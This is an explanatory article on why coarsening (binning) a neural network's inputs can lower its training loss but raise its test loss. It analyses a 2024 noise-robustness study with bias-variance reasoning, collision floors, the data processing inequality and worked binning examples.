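# When coarser inputs lower a neural network's training loss but raise its test loss

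## What was seen when a network was trained on coarsened inputs?

Coarsening an input means replacing its values with fewer, broader ones before giving it to a model. An age of 43 becomes "40 to 49", or a sensor reading becomes "high" or "low". Statisticians usually call this discretisation or binning. It discards information, since you can't recover 43 from "40 to 49". Machine-learning practitioners have therefore tended to regard it as a handicap, expecting a model with less information about each example to fit those examples less well.

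In *Improving Noise Robustness through Abstractions and its Impact on Machine Learning* (June 2024), Ibias, Capała and colleagues at the Sano research centre in Kraków trained a small neural network on the original values of several datasets and then on coarsened versions of them. With coarsened values, the network had a lower training loss but a higher test loss. The researchers were studying noise, and this finding takes up one paragraph of their results.

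### Loss, overfitting and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, or *labels*. *Training loss* is the average loss over the examples used to adjust the weights, and *test loss* is the average over examples held out of training. Many projects also keep a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the usual rule that the test set should have no direct influence on development.

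For yes-or-no tasks the standard loss is *cross-entropy*. If the label $t$ is 1 or 0, and the network gives probability $y$ to the answer 1, the loss on that example is

$$-t\log y-(1-t)\log(1-y).$$

The loss on each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. It is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5, and 4.605 for 0.01. Because confident mistakes add so much to the loss, one network can have both higher accuracy and higher loss than another. For example, suppose two networks are tested on ten examples. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine examples and a wrong answer the same probability on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and its average loss is 0.47. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on eight examples and narrowly misses the other two, giving the right answer 0.4 each time. Its accuracy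 is 80% and its average loss is 0.27.

The *generalisation gap* is test loss minus training loss. If one network has a lower training loss and a higher test loss than another, it also has a wider gap. But a network with a wider gap can still have a lower test loss.

*Overfitting* is a looser word with at least three meanings. In *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026), a study of how seeds take up water, it happens during training, when a flexible model keeps lowering its training error by adapting to the noise in particular weighings and its test error starts to grow. *Self-Shielded Multigroup Microscopic Cross Section Generation Using Targeted Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies the word to a finished network whose training loss is well below its test loss. The nuclear-physics network in that study hardly overfitted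 in this sense, with a training loss of 0.00313 and a test loss of 0.00323. Ibias and colleagues compare two networks, and their "overfitting effect" is that the coarsened-input network did better than the raw-input network in training but worse in testing. That could happen without either network's test loss ever starting to rise during training.

### Bias, variance and the usual expectation

The standard account of test loss splits it into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and collecting its predictions $Y$ for one fixed input. The labels $T$ for that input may vary too, because the world is noisy. For squared error, Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, writes the split as

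$$\mathbb{E}(T-Y)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(T-\mathbb{E}T)^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}T-\mathbb{E}Y)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)^2}_{\text{variance}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Noise is the part that no model can remove. Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average, which comes from each network's dependence on the particular sample it happened to get. Suppose the labels average 3 with a variance of 1, and the networks' predictions average 2.5 with a variance of 0.5. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75.

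The 2024 network minimised cross-entropy rather than squared error, but its loss can still be split into bias and variance. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves this for a family of error measures built from convex functions, which includes cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no task, the central prediction comes from averaging the log-odds, $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, over the trained networks, whereas squared error would require averaging the predictions themselves. Heskes proves that the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, has no clean split of this kind. Bias and variance therefore fit the loss figures in the 2024 study better than its accuracy figures.

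The bias-variance decomposition has no term for training loss. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) argues that the decomposition does not imply that simplifying a model raises its bias and lowers its variance, and that finding this trade-off in some models does not establish it for others. Still, most people's expectation about coarsening comes from informal reasoning based on this trade-off. They expect cruder inputs to make the training data harder to fit and leave the network less room to fit noise, so that training loss rises and the gap between training and test loss shrinks.

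In *Inferring the Number of Quantum State Transfers with Neural Networks* (2026), when data were scarce, networks given the full description of each quantum state reached an average accuracy of 0.90 in training but only 0.74 in validation. Networks given a reduced description, which left out an angle that had no bearing on the answer, reached 0.87 and 0.83. The 2024 result was the opposite, with coarser inputs lowering the training loss and raising the test loss.

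### What coarsening does to one feature

A *feature* (one column of the input data) might have values between 0 and 100, with five examples at 3, 12, 48, 51 and 97. One *cut-point* at 50 makes two *bins*, so 3, 12 and 48 become 0, and 51 and 97 become 1. Nine cut-points at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 make ten bins, and the five values become 0, 1, 4, 5 and 9.

Using two bins erases the large difference between 51 and 97 and makes the small difference between 48 and 51 as large as the feature allows. With ten bins, 48 and 51 still fall in different bins, but they are only one step apart on a scale of nine steps. Coarsening therefore removes some distinctions and exaggerates others, and how much it does of each depends on where the cut-points lie and which numbers are assigned to the bins.

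Most datasets have several features, and people usually coarsen each one separately. A *cell* is the set of all inputs that become identical once every feature is coarsened. Two features with ten bins each make 100 cells. Two training examples form a *collision* when they fall in the same cell but have different labels, and no model that receives only the coarsened input can get both right. The *raw input* is the input before coarsening. It may be rescaled, but it keeps its distinct values.

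### The 2024 experiments

Ibias and colleagues define an abstraction, their word for coarsening, as a map from a set of numbers to a smaller set. They cut each feature's range into consecutive intervals and assign each interval a single value. They hoped that noise would usually leave a reading in the same interval, so the network's input would not change.

The noise study used six numerical datasets, each with two classes. *Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning under Data Uncertainty* (Capała, Tworek and Sousa, 2024) describes five of them in more detail. Two of its three authors also worked on the noise study.

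| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | Classify radar measurements of the upper atmosphere | 351 | 34 |
| Sonar | Tell metal from rock by its sonar signal | 208 | 60 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | Tell cancerous from non-cancerous tissue samples | 569 | 30 |
| Accelerometer | Tell a motor's normal configuration from abnormal ones | 102,000 | 4 |
| Higgs | Tell simulated Higgs-particle events from background | 100,000 | 28 |
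| Air Pressure System Failure | Predict failure, with some values missing | 60,000 | 170 |

The air-pressure data appeared only in the first experiment because of the missing values. All the reported results on training and test loss therefore come from the other five datasets, three of which have fewer than 600 examples.

That first experiment compared four ways of placing the cut-points. Static binning divided a feature's range into 2, 4, 10 or 100 intervals of equal width. Quantile binning put an equal share of the examples into each of 2, 4 or 10 bins (with ten bins, the quantiles are called *deciles*). K-means clustering grouped nearby values into 2, 4, 10 or 100 clusters. The fourth method used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool for judging yes-or-no classifiers, to make a single cut at the point that best separates the two classes.

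The ROC cut is the only one of the four that uses the labels. For each candidate value $x$, let $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ be the shares of the first and second class that lie below $x$. The method picks the $x$ with the largest difference $|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$. This maximises *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, because a classifier that uses only the threshold $x$ has a balanced accuracy of $\frac12(1+|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|)$. Each ROC-cut feature is therefore a small classifier, fitted to the training labels before the network's training starts.

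Ibias and colleagues ran logistic regression, random forests (large collections of decision trees), support vector machines and a neural network on all these versions, with five random seeds. ROC cuts gave the best accuracy on average. Deciles were best for the breast cancer and Higgs data, and a single cut at the median was best for Sonar. On Sonar, the ROC cuts and the quantiles beat raw data with all four methods. Rescaling cannot explain the random forest's gain there, because decision trees split on thresholds and are unaffected by a feature's scale.

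The group used ROC cuts and deciles in the network experiments because these had scored best. They made that choice using the same datasets as the network experiments. If the held-out examples overlapped, this broke the rule that test data should be kept out of development. But choosing this way would make the coarsened inputs look better, so it cannot explain their higher test loss.

The network has three hidden layers, of 100, 50 and 25 units, and a single output that gives a probability. It uses leaky rectified linear units, which pass positive sums unchanged and shrink negative ones. It trains on cross-entropy with RMSprop, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The group did not tune the network because they wanted an "average" one. They expected a very good network to do well on any version of the data, which would hide the differences between versions.

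They then trained three copies of the network: one on raw data scaled to the range 0 to 1, one on ROC-cut data and one on deciles. All three used the same training and test sets and started from the same initial weights. The group correctly computed the cut-points on the training data and applied them unchanged to new data. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

### The result on clean data

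With no noise added, they expected raw data to do slightly better than coarsened data. Test accuracy was mixed, and coarsened data "sometimes" did better. They also observed that coarsened inputs gave lower loss and higher accuracy than raw ones in training, but higher loss and lower accuracy in testing.

These two statements about test accuracy seem to conflict. They probably refer to different datasets, with coarsening raising test accuracy on some and lowering it on others, but Ibias and colleagues do not say so. Their closing section repeats only that coarsening improved training and that the improvement did not carry over to the test phase. They consider this promising and suggest that coarsened inputs might outperform raw ones overall if someone found a way to transfer the gain in fit to new data.

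That reading seems too optimistic, because the test loss rose. A lower training loss is useful when it comes from regularities that new data share. Coarsening could instead have made chance patterns in the training sample easier to fit, in which case there is no gain to transfer.

### The noise experiments

In the rest of the study, the group added Gaussian noise to every feature, with a strength of up to 10% of that feature's range, and left the labels unchanged. In a preliminary test, they recomputed the cut-points on the noisy data to measure how much the bins shifted. Bin sizes changed by as much as 40%, but only by up to about 10% with the better method for each dataset.

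They then put noise into the training data only, the test data only, or both, and recorded how far accuracy moved from its level on clean data. The table lists the input type whose accuracy moved least. A dash means they don't identify one in the text.

| Noise added to | Ionosphere | Sonar | Breast cancer | Accelerometer | Higgs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Deciles | Deciles | – | ROC cut | ROC cut |
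| Test data only | Deciles | Raw | Raw | ROC cut | ROC cut |
| Both | Raw | Raw | – | ROC cut | ROC cut |

Results varied least with ROC cuts on the two large datasets in all three noise situations. The small datasets were much less consistent. Results varied least with raw data on Sonar and breast cancer when only the test data were noisy, and on Ionosphere and Sonar when both the training and test data were. When only the training data were noisy, raw data tied on one dataset, which the group does not name. The group still counts its hypothesis as confirmed in all three situations. Across the clean case and the three noisy ones together, the spread in accuracy was smallest with deciles on Ionosphere and Sonar and with ROC cuts on the two large datasets.

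Another problem is that the group judges robustness by how much a network's accuracy varies, and a network with small variation can still be inaccurate. A network that falls from 90% to 84% under noise varies more than one that stays at 80%, but it is still more accurate. The group does plot average accuracy, and describes the accuracy lost through coarsening as almost negligible. The experiments make a reasonable case that coarsening makes a network's accuracy more stable on large, noisy datasets, but the case for small datasets is weak. None of the experiments helps explain why the training loss fell.

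### What the study leaves open

Ibias and colleagues give no loss values for the effect in their text, so its size is unknown. They also do not say whether it appeared with ROC cuts, deciles or both, or how long they trained. Training length matters a good deal because, if all networks train for the same number of steps, one that fits faster will have a lower training loss but may already have passed its best test loss.

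They also do not say which datasets showed the effect, and coarsening affects the datasets very differently. The accelerometer data have four features, so one cut per feature leaves at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells for 102,000 examples, and the network can give at most 16 different outputs. Assuming an ordinary random split with most of the data in the training set, each well-filled cell would hold thousands of training examples. Training and test loss should then be almost equal, so a wide gap from ROC cuts seems unlikely. Sonar has 60 features, and one cut in each allows more than $10^{18}$ cells for 208 examples. Nearly every example could have its own cell, which would make memorising easy. If the effect came mainly from the small datasets, it would also rest on very few test examples. Holding out a fifth of the Sonar data gives a test set of about 42, and a handful of confident mistakes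 could noticeably change the average loss.

Other work by the same people does not fill these gaps. The June 2024 text appears to be the only version of the study. An earlier conference abstract by Capała, Varma and Sousa (2023), in *Noise management in Machine Learning*, seems to describe the same project but contains no loss figures. The feature-stability study by Capała, Tworek and Sousa uses the same five datasets and ten synthetic ones, but it tests how classifiers handle missing values and includes no neural network training. It contains a useful warning about using too many bins. With $N$ examples in two equally common classes and $n$ equally filled bins, the share of one class in a bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n/(4N)}$ by chance. For deciles on all 208 Sonar examples, that is about 0.11, so one class could easily make up 60% of a bin even if the feature carries no information.

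A year later, Ibias returned to overfitting in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (2025) but did not address the effect. The paper argues that overfitting is inherent in any method that learns by minimising a loss, because the training examples and any new examples pose slightly different minimisation problems. The proof assumes that two different sets of weights must give different outputs on every input, which is false in general. Even if the conclusion held, it would apply to raw and coarsened inputs alike, so it could not explain a difference between them. The paper's experiment trains a learner ten times over on the breast cancer data, using a method that does not minimise a loss. Test accuracy stayed at 95.32% throughout, but the experiment does not compare raw and coarsened inputs.

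The 2024 effect is hard to explain mainly because three things changed at once when the group replaced the raw data with coarsened data.

Binning may have changed the scale of the inputs. The raw features ran from 0 to 1, but the paper on the noise study doesn't include the numbers used for the bins. In the feature-stability study, Capała and two colleagues coded equal-width bins by bin number. If the noise study did the same with deciles, the inputs ran from 0 to 9 or from 1 to 10, and their spread was around ten times that of a feature distributed evenly between 0 and 1. Gradient descent can behave quite differently on inputs of that size, even when they carry no more information.

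The ROC cuts also used the training labels, unlike the deciles, so the networks trained on them received features already tuned to the training answers. A lower training loss with ROC cuts alone would suggest that the labels were responsible, but if deciles lowered it too, the labels could not be the full explanation.

The number of distinct values per feature also fell, to two with ROC cuts and ten with deciles. Of the three changes, this is the only one that coarsening always causes. Ibias and colleagues ran no comparison that isolates its effect. For example, they did not train the same network on the same split using raw data rescaled to match the deciles, or using a single cut at each feature's median, chosen without the labels.

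## How can removing information lower the training loss?

If several conditions hold, coarsening the inputs cannot lower the training loss, because a network given the raw input can compute the coarsened input itself and reach any fit that the coarsened data allow. Ordinary training can break these conditions, and when coarsening does lower the training loss, at least one of them has failed.

### The proposition

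Let $T$ be the coarsening, so that a model receives $T(x)$ instead of the raw input $x$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the *function class* of the raw-input model, meaning the set of input-output functions it can represent, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the function class of the coarsened-input model. Write $\hat L$ for the average loss on the training examples, and $g\circ T$ for the function that coarsens its input and then applies $g$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains $g\circ T$ for every $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$, then

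$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\hat L(f)\;\le\;\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\hat L(g\circ T).$$

For the proof, take the $g$ with the lowest training loss. By assumption, the raw-input model can represent $g\circ T$. That function gives every training example the same prediction as before, so its loss is the same. The best function in $\mathcal{F}$ is at least as good as this one. (If no function quite attains the minimum, the argument works for functions as close to it as you like.)

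This argument applies to any type of loss, whether or not the labels make sense. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove the general principle that enlarging a set of models never raises the lowest loss achievable with it.

The condition on $\mathcal{F}$ is also weaker than it looks, because the two functions only have to agree on the training inputs. A network of leaky rectified linear units is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a cut-point. But if the cut is at age 40 and the nearest training examples are aged 39 and 41, the network can rise steeply from 0 to 1 between those ages and match the jump on every training example.

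### Which premise failed?

A model given the raw input may be unable to represent the target function. Logistic regression on age can only produce a curve that always rises or always falls, but with a separate weight for each age band, it can fit one that rises and then falls.

Alternatively, training may have stopped short of the minimum. The proposition compares the lowest losses that any weights could give, but gradient descent may get closer to the minimum with one version of the inputs than with another.

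The size of the 2024 network helps separate these two explanations. With Sonar's 60 features, it has 12,451 weights for at most 208 training examples. It can almost certainly fit every training label, provided no two identical raw inputs have different labels. Its lowest possible loss on the raw data would then be close to zero, so coarsening the data could hardly lower it further. If the effect appeared on Sonar, incomplete training is therefore the more likely cause. On Higgs, the network has 9,251 weights for up to 100,000 examples, so it probably can't memorise them all, and either explanation could apply.

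The argument also fails if an example's code depends on its own label. $T$ is then not a function of the raw input, because two examples with identical raw inputs can receive different codes. Using labels to choose a cut-point does not by itself cause this. Once fixed, the cut is an ordinary threshold on the raw input, and a raw-input model that can represent thresholds could also have used it. The ROC cuts in the 2024 study are of this kind. They could have lowered the training loss by making the network easier to train, but not below what a fully trained and sufficiently flexible raw-input network could reach.

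Finally, the two models may not have been minimising the same thing. Many training procedures add a penalty on large weights, and the effect of that penalty depends on the scale of the inputs. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work this out for linear models. In ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, take uncorrelated features and no noise. The fitted weight is then the true weight multiplied by

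$$\frac{nv}{nv+\lambda},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $v$ is the feature's variance and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Let $n=208$ and $\lambda=10$, and suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its variance is then 1/12, and the fitted weight is 63% of the true one. Multiplying the feature by ten raises this to 99%. The rescaled feature carries the same information, but a smaller weight now has the same effect on the output and incurs a smaller penalty, so the model fits the data more closely.

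The position of a cut matters for the same reason. With the same $n$ and $\lambda$, a yes-or-no feature that splits the examples in half keeps 84% of its weight, and one that splits them 5% to 95% keeps 50%. Larsson and Wallin also compared two ways of scaling four real datasets for the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. On one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under one scaling all had zero weight under the other.

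Ibias and colleagues mention no weight penalty, so a changed objective is an unlikely explanation for their result.

### Collisions put a floor under the loss

Coarsening can also push the training loss up, by creating collisions. If a share $q$ of the examples in a cell are positive, and the model gives every example there the same probability $p$ of being positive, the average cross-entropy in the cell is

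$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p=q$, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs the observed frequency. The loss is then the *entropy* of the labels in the cell, a measure of how mixed they are.

Take a cell with 8 training examples, 6 of them positive. The best output is 0.75, and the loss is

$$-0.75\ln 0.75-0.25\ln 0.25=0.562\text{ nats},$$

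where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Being more confident makes things worse. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.655, because the two negative examples then cost so much.

The floor on the training loss over the whole training set is the average of these cell entropies, weighted by the number of examples in each cell. If the training set has 100 examples and the other 92 are in cells with only one label, the floor is 0.08 × 0.562, or about 0.045 nats. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for any number of possible labels.

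Such floors are common in language modeling, because the same words can have different continuations. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) writes the training loss as the sum of the floor, which is the average entropy of the labels given the input, and a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Thrampoulidis also shows that a model with finite weights can't reach the floor if some labels never occur with a given input. For example, if all the labels in a cell are positive, the ideal output is exactly 1, which a network can approach only by letting its weights grow. Two networks with the same floor can therefore have different training losses because one trained for longer.

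Merging cells never lowers the floor. Suppose a finer coding had split the 8 examples into two groups of 4, one with 4 positives and the other with 2. The groups' floors would be 0 and 0.693 nats, averaging 0.347. Merging them would raise the floor to 0.562. Whatever lowered the training loss in the 2024 study therefore had to outweigh any rise in the floor.

### How many cells are there?

How much the floor matters depends on how often examples share a cell. The table gives the number of possible cells for the five datasets in the network experiments if every feature gets either one cut or ten bins.

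| Dataset | Examples | Features | Possible cells, one cut per feature | Possible cells, ten bins per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 102,000 | 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| Higgs | 100,000 | 28 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 10³⁴ |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 10⁶⁰ |

With one cut per feature, the accelerometer data average 6,375 examples per cell. With ten bins, they average about 10.

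Suppose the labels were fair coin flips, so that a model could do better than chance on the training data only by memorising them. Giving every example a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.693 nats. If every example had its own cell, the model could bring the training loss to zero. With two examples in each cell, the lowest possible loss would average 0.347, because half the pairs would have matching labels by chance. With ten, it would average 0.640, and with 6,375 it would be within 0.0001 of 0.693. One cut per feature therefore almost rules out memorising the accelerometer data. Ten bins allow a little memorising, and more in cells with few examples.

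On Higgs, as on Sonar, the number of possible cells hardly limits memorising. If the features were independent and each cut split the data in half, we would expect only about 19 pairs among 100,000 examples to share a cell. The size of the network would limit memorising on Higgs instead.

But most of the possible cells are empty. A dataset can't occupy more cells than it has examples, and correlated features rule out many combinations. If two features always rise and fall together, cutting both at the median fills two cells instead of four. If Sonar's 60 features formed ten groups whose members always rose and fell together, cutting each feature once at the median would fill at most 1,024 of the roughly 10¹⁸ possible cells.

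Real correlations are less regular, and the number of shared cells is very sensitive to their strength. If each Sonar feature, cut at its median, falls on the same side as its neighbour 90% of the time, and there is no other dependence between features, the expected number of pairs of examples sharing a cell is about 0.09 among the 208 examples. At 95% agreement, it is about 30. The floor is easy to calculate from the coded training data by grouping identical rows and checking their labels, but it can't be inferred from the number of features alone.

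### What the data processing inequality rules out

Information theory has a counterpart to the proposition that concerns the whole population rather than a training sample. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ between an input $X$ and a label $Y$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the input. The *data processing inequality* states that

$$I(T(X);Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

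Processing an input cannot add information about the label. If the 8 examples above were the entire population, knowing which group of 4 an example belonged to would reduce the uncertainty about its label by 0.216 nats, from 0.562 to 0.347. Merging the groups would lose that information, and no later processing could recover it.

According to *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011), the lowest expected loss achievable from raw data is never higher than the lowest achievable from a feature computed from that data. This result applies to ideal predictors, which can use any function of their input and know the true probabilities. A trained network can represent only some functions and learns from a limited sample, and either limit can make a coarser input more useful.

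#### Limited models

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to illustrate the effect of a model's limits. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but any realistic reader would learn almost nothing until it was decrypted. They therefore define *usable information* relative to a set of models, as how much the lowest loss those models can achieve falls when they can see the input. Processing the input can increase this quantity. Xu and colleagues call that a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better description. The inequality still holds, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) similarly trace the apparent paradox to classical information theory's assumption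 that observers have unlimited computing power.

Coarsening can have this effect too. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) constructs three yes-or-no variables in which any two are unrelated unless you also know the third. In one setting, the first variable is "yes" about 97% of the time when the other two match and about 3% of the time when they differ. A model that adds up separate contributions from those two inputs can't do better than guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit (0.693 nats). If the model receives only whether the inputs match, four possible inputs become two, and its lowest loss drops to 0.177 bits. The mutual information between the input and the first variable is 0.823 bits in both cases.

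That coarsening combines two features, however. Ibias and colleagues coarsened each feature separately, which cannot produce a "match" feature.

In Dehghani's other example, coarsening the inputs instead raises the lowest loss an additive model can reach. The example has six inputs in two groups of three, and a group makes the output more likely only when all three of its inputs are active. Coarsening the inputs in two steps raises the share of the available information that the additive model captures from 55% to 96% and then to 100%. But the available information falls from 0.157 to 0.029 and then 0.024 bits, so the model captures less in total. Coarsened data can therefore look simpler to model only because coarsening has removed most of the information that predicts the output.

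#### Limited samples

A small sample is a problem even for a model of exactly the right form. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. Their classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from the training data and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. With unlimited data, it becomes the best possible classifier. They then project the data onto fewer dimensions while preserving the full difference between the centres. For any finite, balanced training set, their approximate formula for the error gives a lower value after the projection.

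Under their formula, removing dimensions helps less as the amount of training data grows. When 2,000 dimensions are reduced to 1,000 and the class centres are three standard deviations apart, the test error falls from about 26% to 20% with 100 training examples per class, but only from 7.1% to 6.9% with 10,000 per class. The best possible classifier has an error of 6.7% with either number of dimensions. The discarded dimensions held no information about the class, but estimating the centres along them added error. Binning individual features may discard useful information as well.

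In 1968 Hughes modelled a set of measurements as a finite number of cells and calculated the average accuracy of a classifier that estimates the class probabilities in each cell from a fixed training set. As the number of cells grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. 37steps' *Hughes phenomenon*, an article on a pattern-recognition website, explains why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Hughes averaged over a different set of imaginary problems for each number of cells, as Van Campenhout pointed out in 1978, so the curves do not show what happens when someone divides the cells of one problem more finely.

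These results on limited samples describe cases in which removing information improves performance on new data, whereas the 2024 network had a higher test loss on coarsened inputs. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, identify a condition that helps explain how both outcomes are possible. When the input fully determines the label, every model with the lowest training loss is guaranteed to do well on new data if the processed input keeps what the models need to predict the label but leaves them unable to tell apart examples with the same label.

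Reducing the number of distinct values does not necessarily make examples indistinguishable. Even with one cut per feature, which leaves two possible values for each, a network may still be able to tell all the Sonar examples apart.

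## Can binning make a model more flexible?

Binning can make a simple model more flexible if each bin gets its own weight, as with logistic regression on age bands. Coarser inputs can then lower the training loss even if the binned and unbinned models both reach their lowest possible training loss.

### One weight per bin, or one for the whole feature

*One-hot coding* replaces a feature with one column for each bin. The column for the bin that contains the value holds a 1, and the others hold 0. With ten equal bins between 0 and 100, a value of 43 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A linear model multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results, so its output for 43 is the fifth weight. As the value moves from 0 to 100, the output follows a *step function*, which is flat within each bin and can jump to any height at a cut-point. The model has ten adjustable numbers, whereas a straight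 line has two, a slope and an intercept.

*Ordinal coding* gives the model the bin's number as a single value, so 43 becomes 4. A linear model then has one slope for the whole feature. Its output still moves in steps, but the steps all have the same height and direction. The model has two adjustable numbers, as it did with the raw input.

With only two bins, the codings are equivalent, because a slope and an intercept can produce any two heights. The choice of coding therefore can't have affected what the 2024 network could represent with ROC cuts, though it could have with deciles.

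The same bins can make one model more flexible and another less flexible. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library, fits a linear regression and a decision tree to 100 noisy points along a sine curve (*Using KBinsDiscretizer to discretize continuous features*). On the raw data, the regression can only produce a straight line, while the tree can split the points almost anywhere. With ten one-hot bins, the two models make identical predictions because each can only give one value per bin.

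### A worked example

An example simple enough to solve by hand reproduces the pattern in the 2024 study. Suppose that 100 training examples have values of $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each label is $x$ plus random noise with variance 1. One model fits a straight line, and the other uses ten one-hot bins with ten examples in each. Both minimise squared error. For the test loss, we draw new labels at the same 100 values of $x$.

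The best-fitting weight for a bin is the average of its ten training labels. The noise in that average has a variance of 1/10. A new label has its own independent noise, so the variances add, and noise contributes 1 + 1/10 to the expected test loss. But each training label is part of the average and pulls the average toward itself, so noise contributes only 1 − 1/10 to the expected training loss.

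With $k$ bins and $n$ examples, the 1/10 becomes $k/n$. The same formula holds for any least-squares fit with $k$ independent weights, including the straight line. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the resulting generalisation gap as $2k/n$ times the noise variance.

Binning also adds some bias. The true function rises by $1/k$ across a bin, while the model's output stays flat. The average squared distance between an evenly spread quantity and its mean is its range squared, divided by 12, so the squared bias is $1/(12k^2)$. For the binned model, this gives

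$$\text{training loss}\approx 1+\frac{1}{12k^2}-\frac{k}{n},\qquad \text{test loss}\approx 1+\frac{1}{12k^2}+\frac{k}{n}.$$

The straight line has two weights and no bias, so its expected training loss is 0.98 and its expected test loss is 1.02. The ten-bin model has a training loss of 0.901 and a test loss of 1.101. Coarsening lowered the training loss and raised the test loss, even though both models were fully trained and the cut-points were placed without using the labels.

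The bias from the discarded information accounts for only 0.0008 of the 0.081 rise in test loss. The rest is variance from the eight extra weights. The results with ordinal coding confirm this, because it discards the same information but uses only two weights. Its training loss is 0.981 and its test loss is 1.021, almost the same as the line's.

These test losses are slightly too low for most real uses, where both the inputs and the labels are new. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that new inputs never lower the expected test loss of a least-squares fit. In this example, the line's loss would stay at about 1.02, but the loss with ten equal-width bins would rise to about 1.11 because random sampling leaves some bins with fewer than ten examples.

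### How many bins are best?

More bins reduce the bias but increase the variance. Setting the derivative of the test loss to zero gives

$$\frac1n-\frac{1}{6k^3}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\left(\frac n6\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 100 examples, the best number of bins is about 2.6. The test loss is 1.039 with three bins and 1.041 with two, so even the best number of bins does worse than the straight line. Because the best number grows with the cube root of $n$, doubling it takes eight times as much data. Ten bins would be the best choice for about 6,000 examples.

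The general rule comes from Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, a study of the plots of bin averages that economists often use to summarise large datasets. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the true function's squared slope averages $S$, their formula becomes

$$k=\left(\frac{nS}{6\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The right number of bins increases with the steepness of the function and decreases with the noise in the labels. Cattaneo and colleagues criticise the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins, since either number may be too small or too large for the data.

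*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) also arrives at the cube root of $n$, but as a level to exceed, arguing that the error from binning becomes negligible once the number of bins is far above it. Explainable boosting machines add up a separate curve for each feature, built from small decision trees on binned data. Trees can treat neighbouring bins as one, so extra bins need not add much variance, whereas in a linear model with a free weight for each bin, every extra bin adds variance.

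### When the true function is curved

Now suppose the true function is $\sin(2\pi x)$, which rises, falls and rises again. Its variance is 0.5. A straight line fits it badly, accounting for at most 0.304 and leaving a squared bias of 0.196. Ten bins reduce the squared bias to 0.016. The table gives the expected losses for both true functions, with 100 examples and a noise variance of 1 as before.

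| Model | Weights | True function $x$: training | True function $x$: test | True function $\sin(2\pi x)$: training | True function $\sin(2\pi x)$: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line on raw input | 2 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.176 | 1.216 |
| Ten bins, ordinal | 2 | 0.981 | 1.021 | 1.173 | 1.213 |
| Three bins, one-hot | 3 | 0.979 | 1.039 | 1.128 | 1.188 |
| Seven bins, one-hot | 7 | 0.932 | 1.072 | 0.963 | 1.103 |
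| Ten bins, one-hot | 10 | 0.901 | 1.101 | 0.916 | 1.116 |

For the sine curve, ten one-hot bins give lower training and test loss than the line. Seven bins give a slightly lower test loss than ten, but a higher training loss. Ordinal coding barely helps, because equal steps in one direction can't follow a curve that rises and falls.

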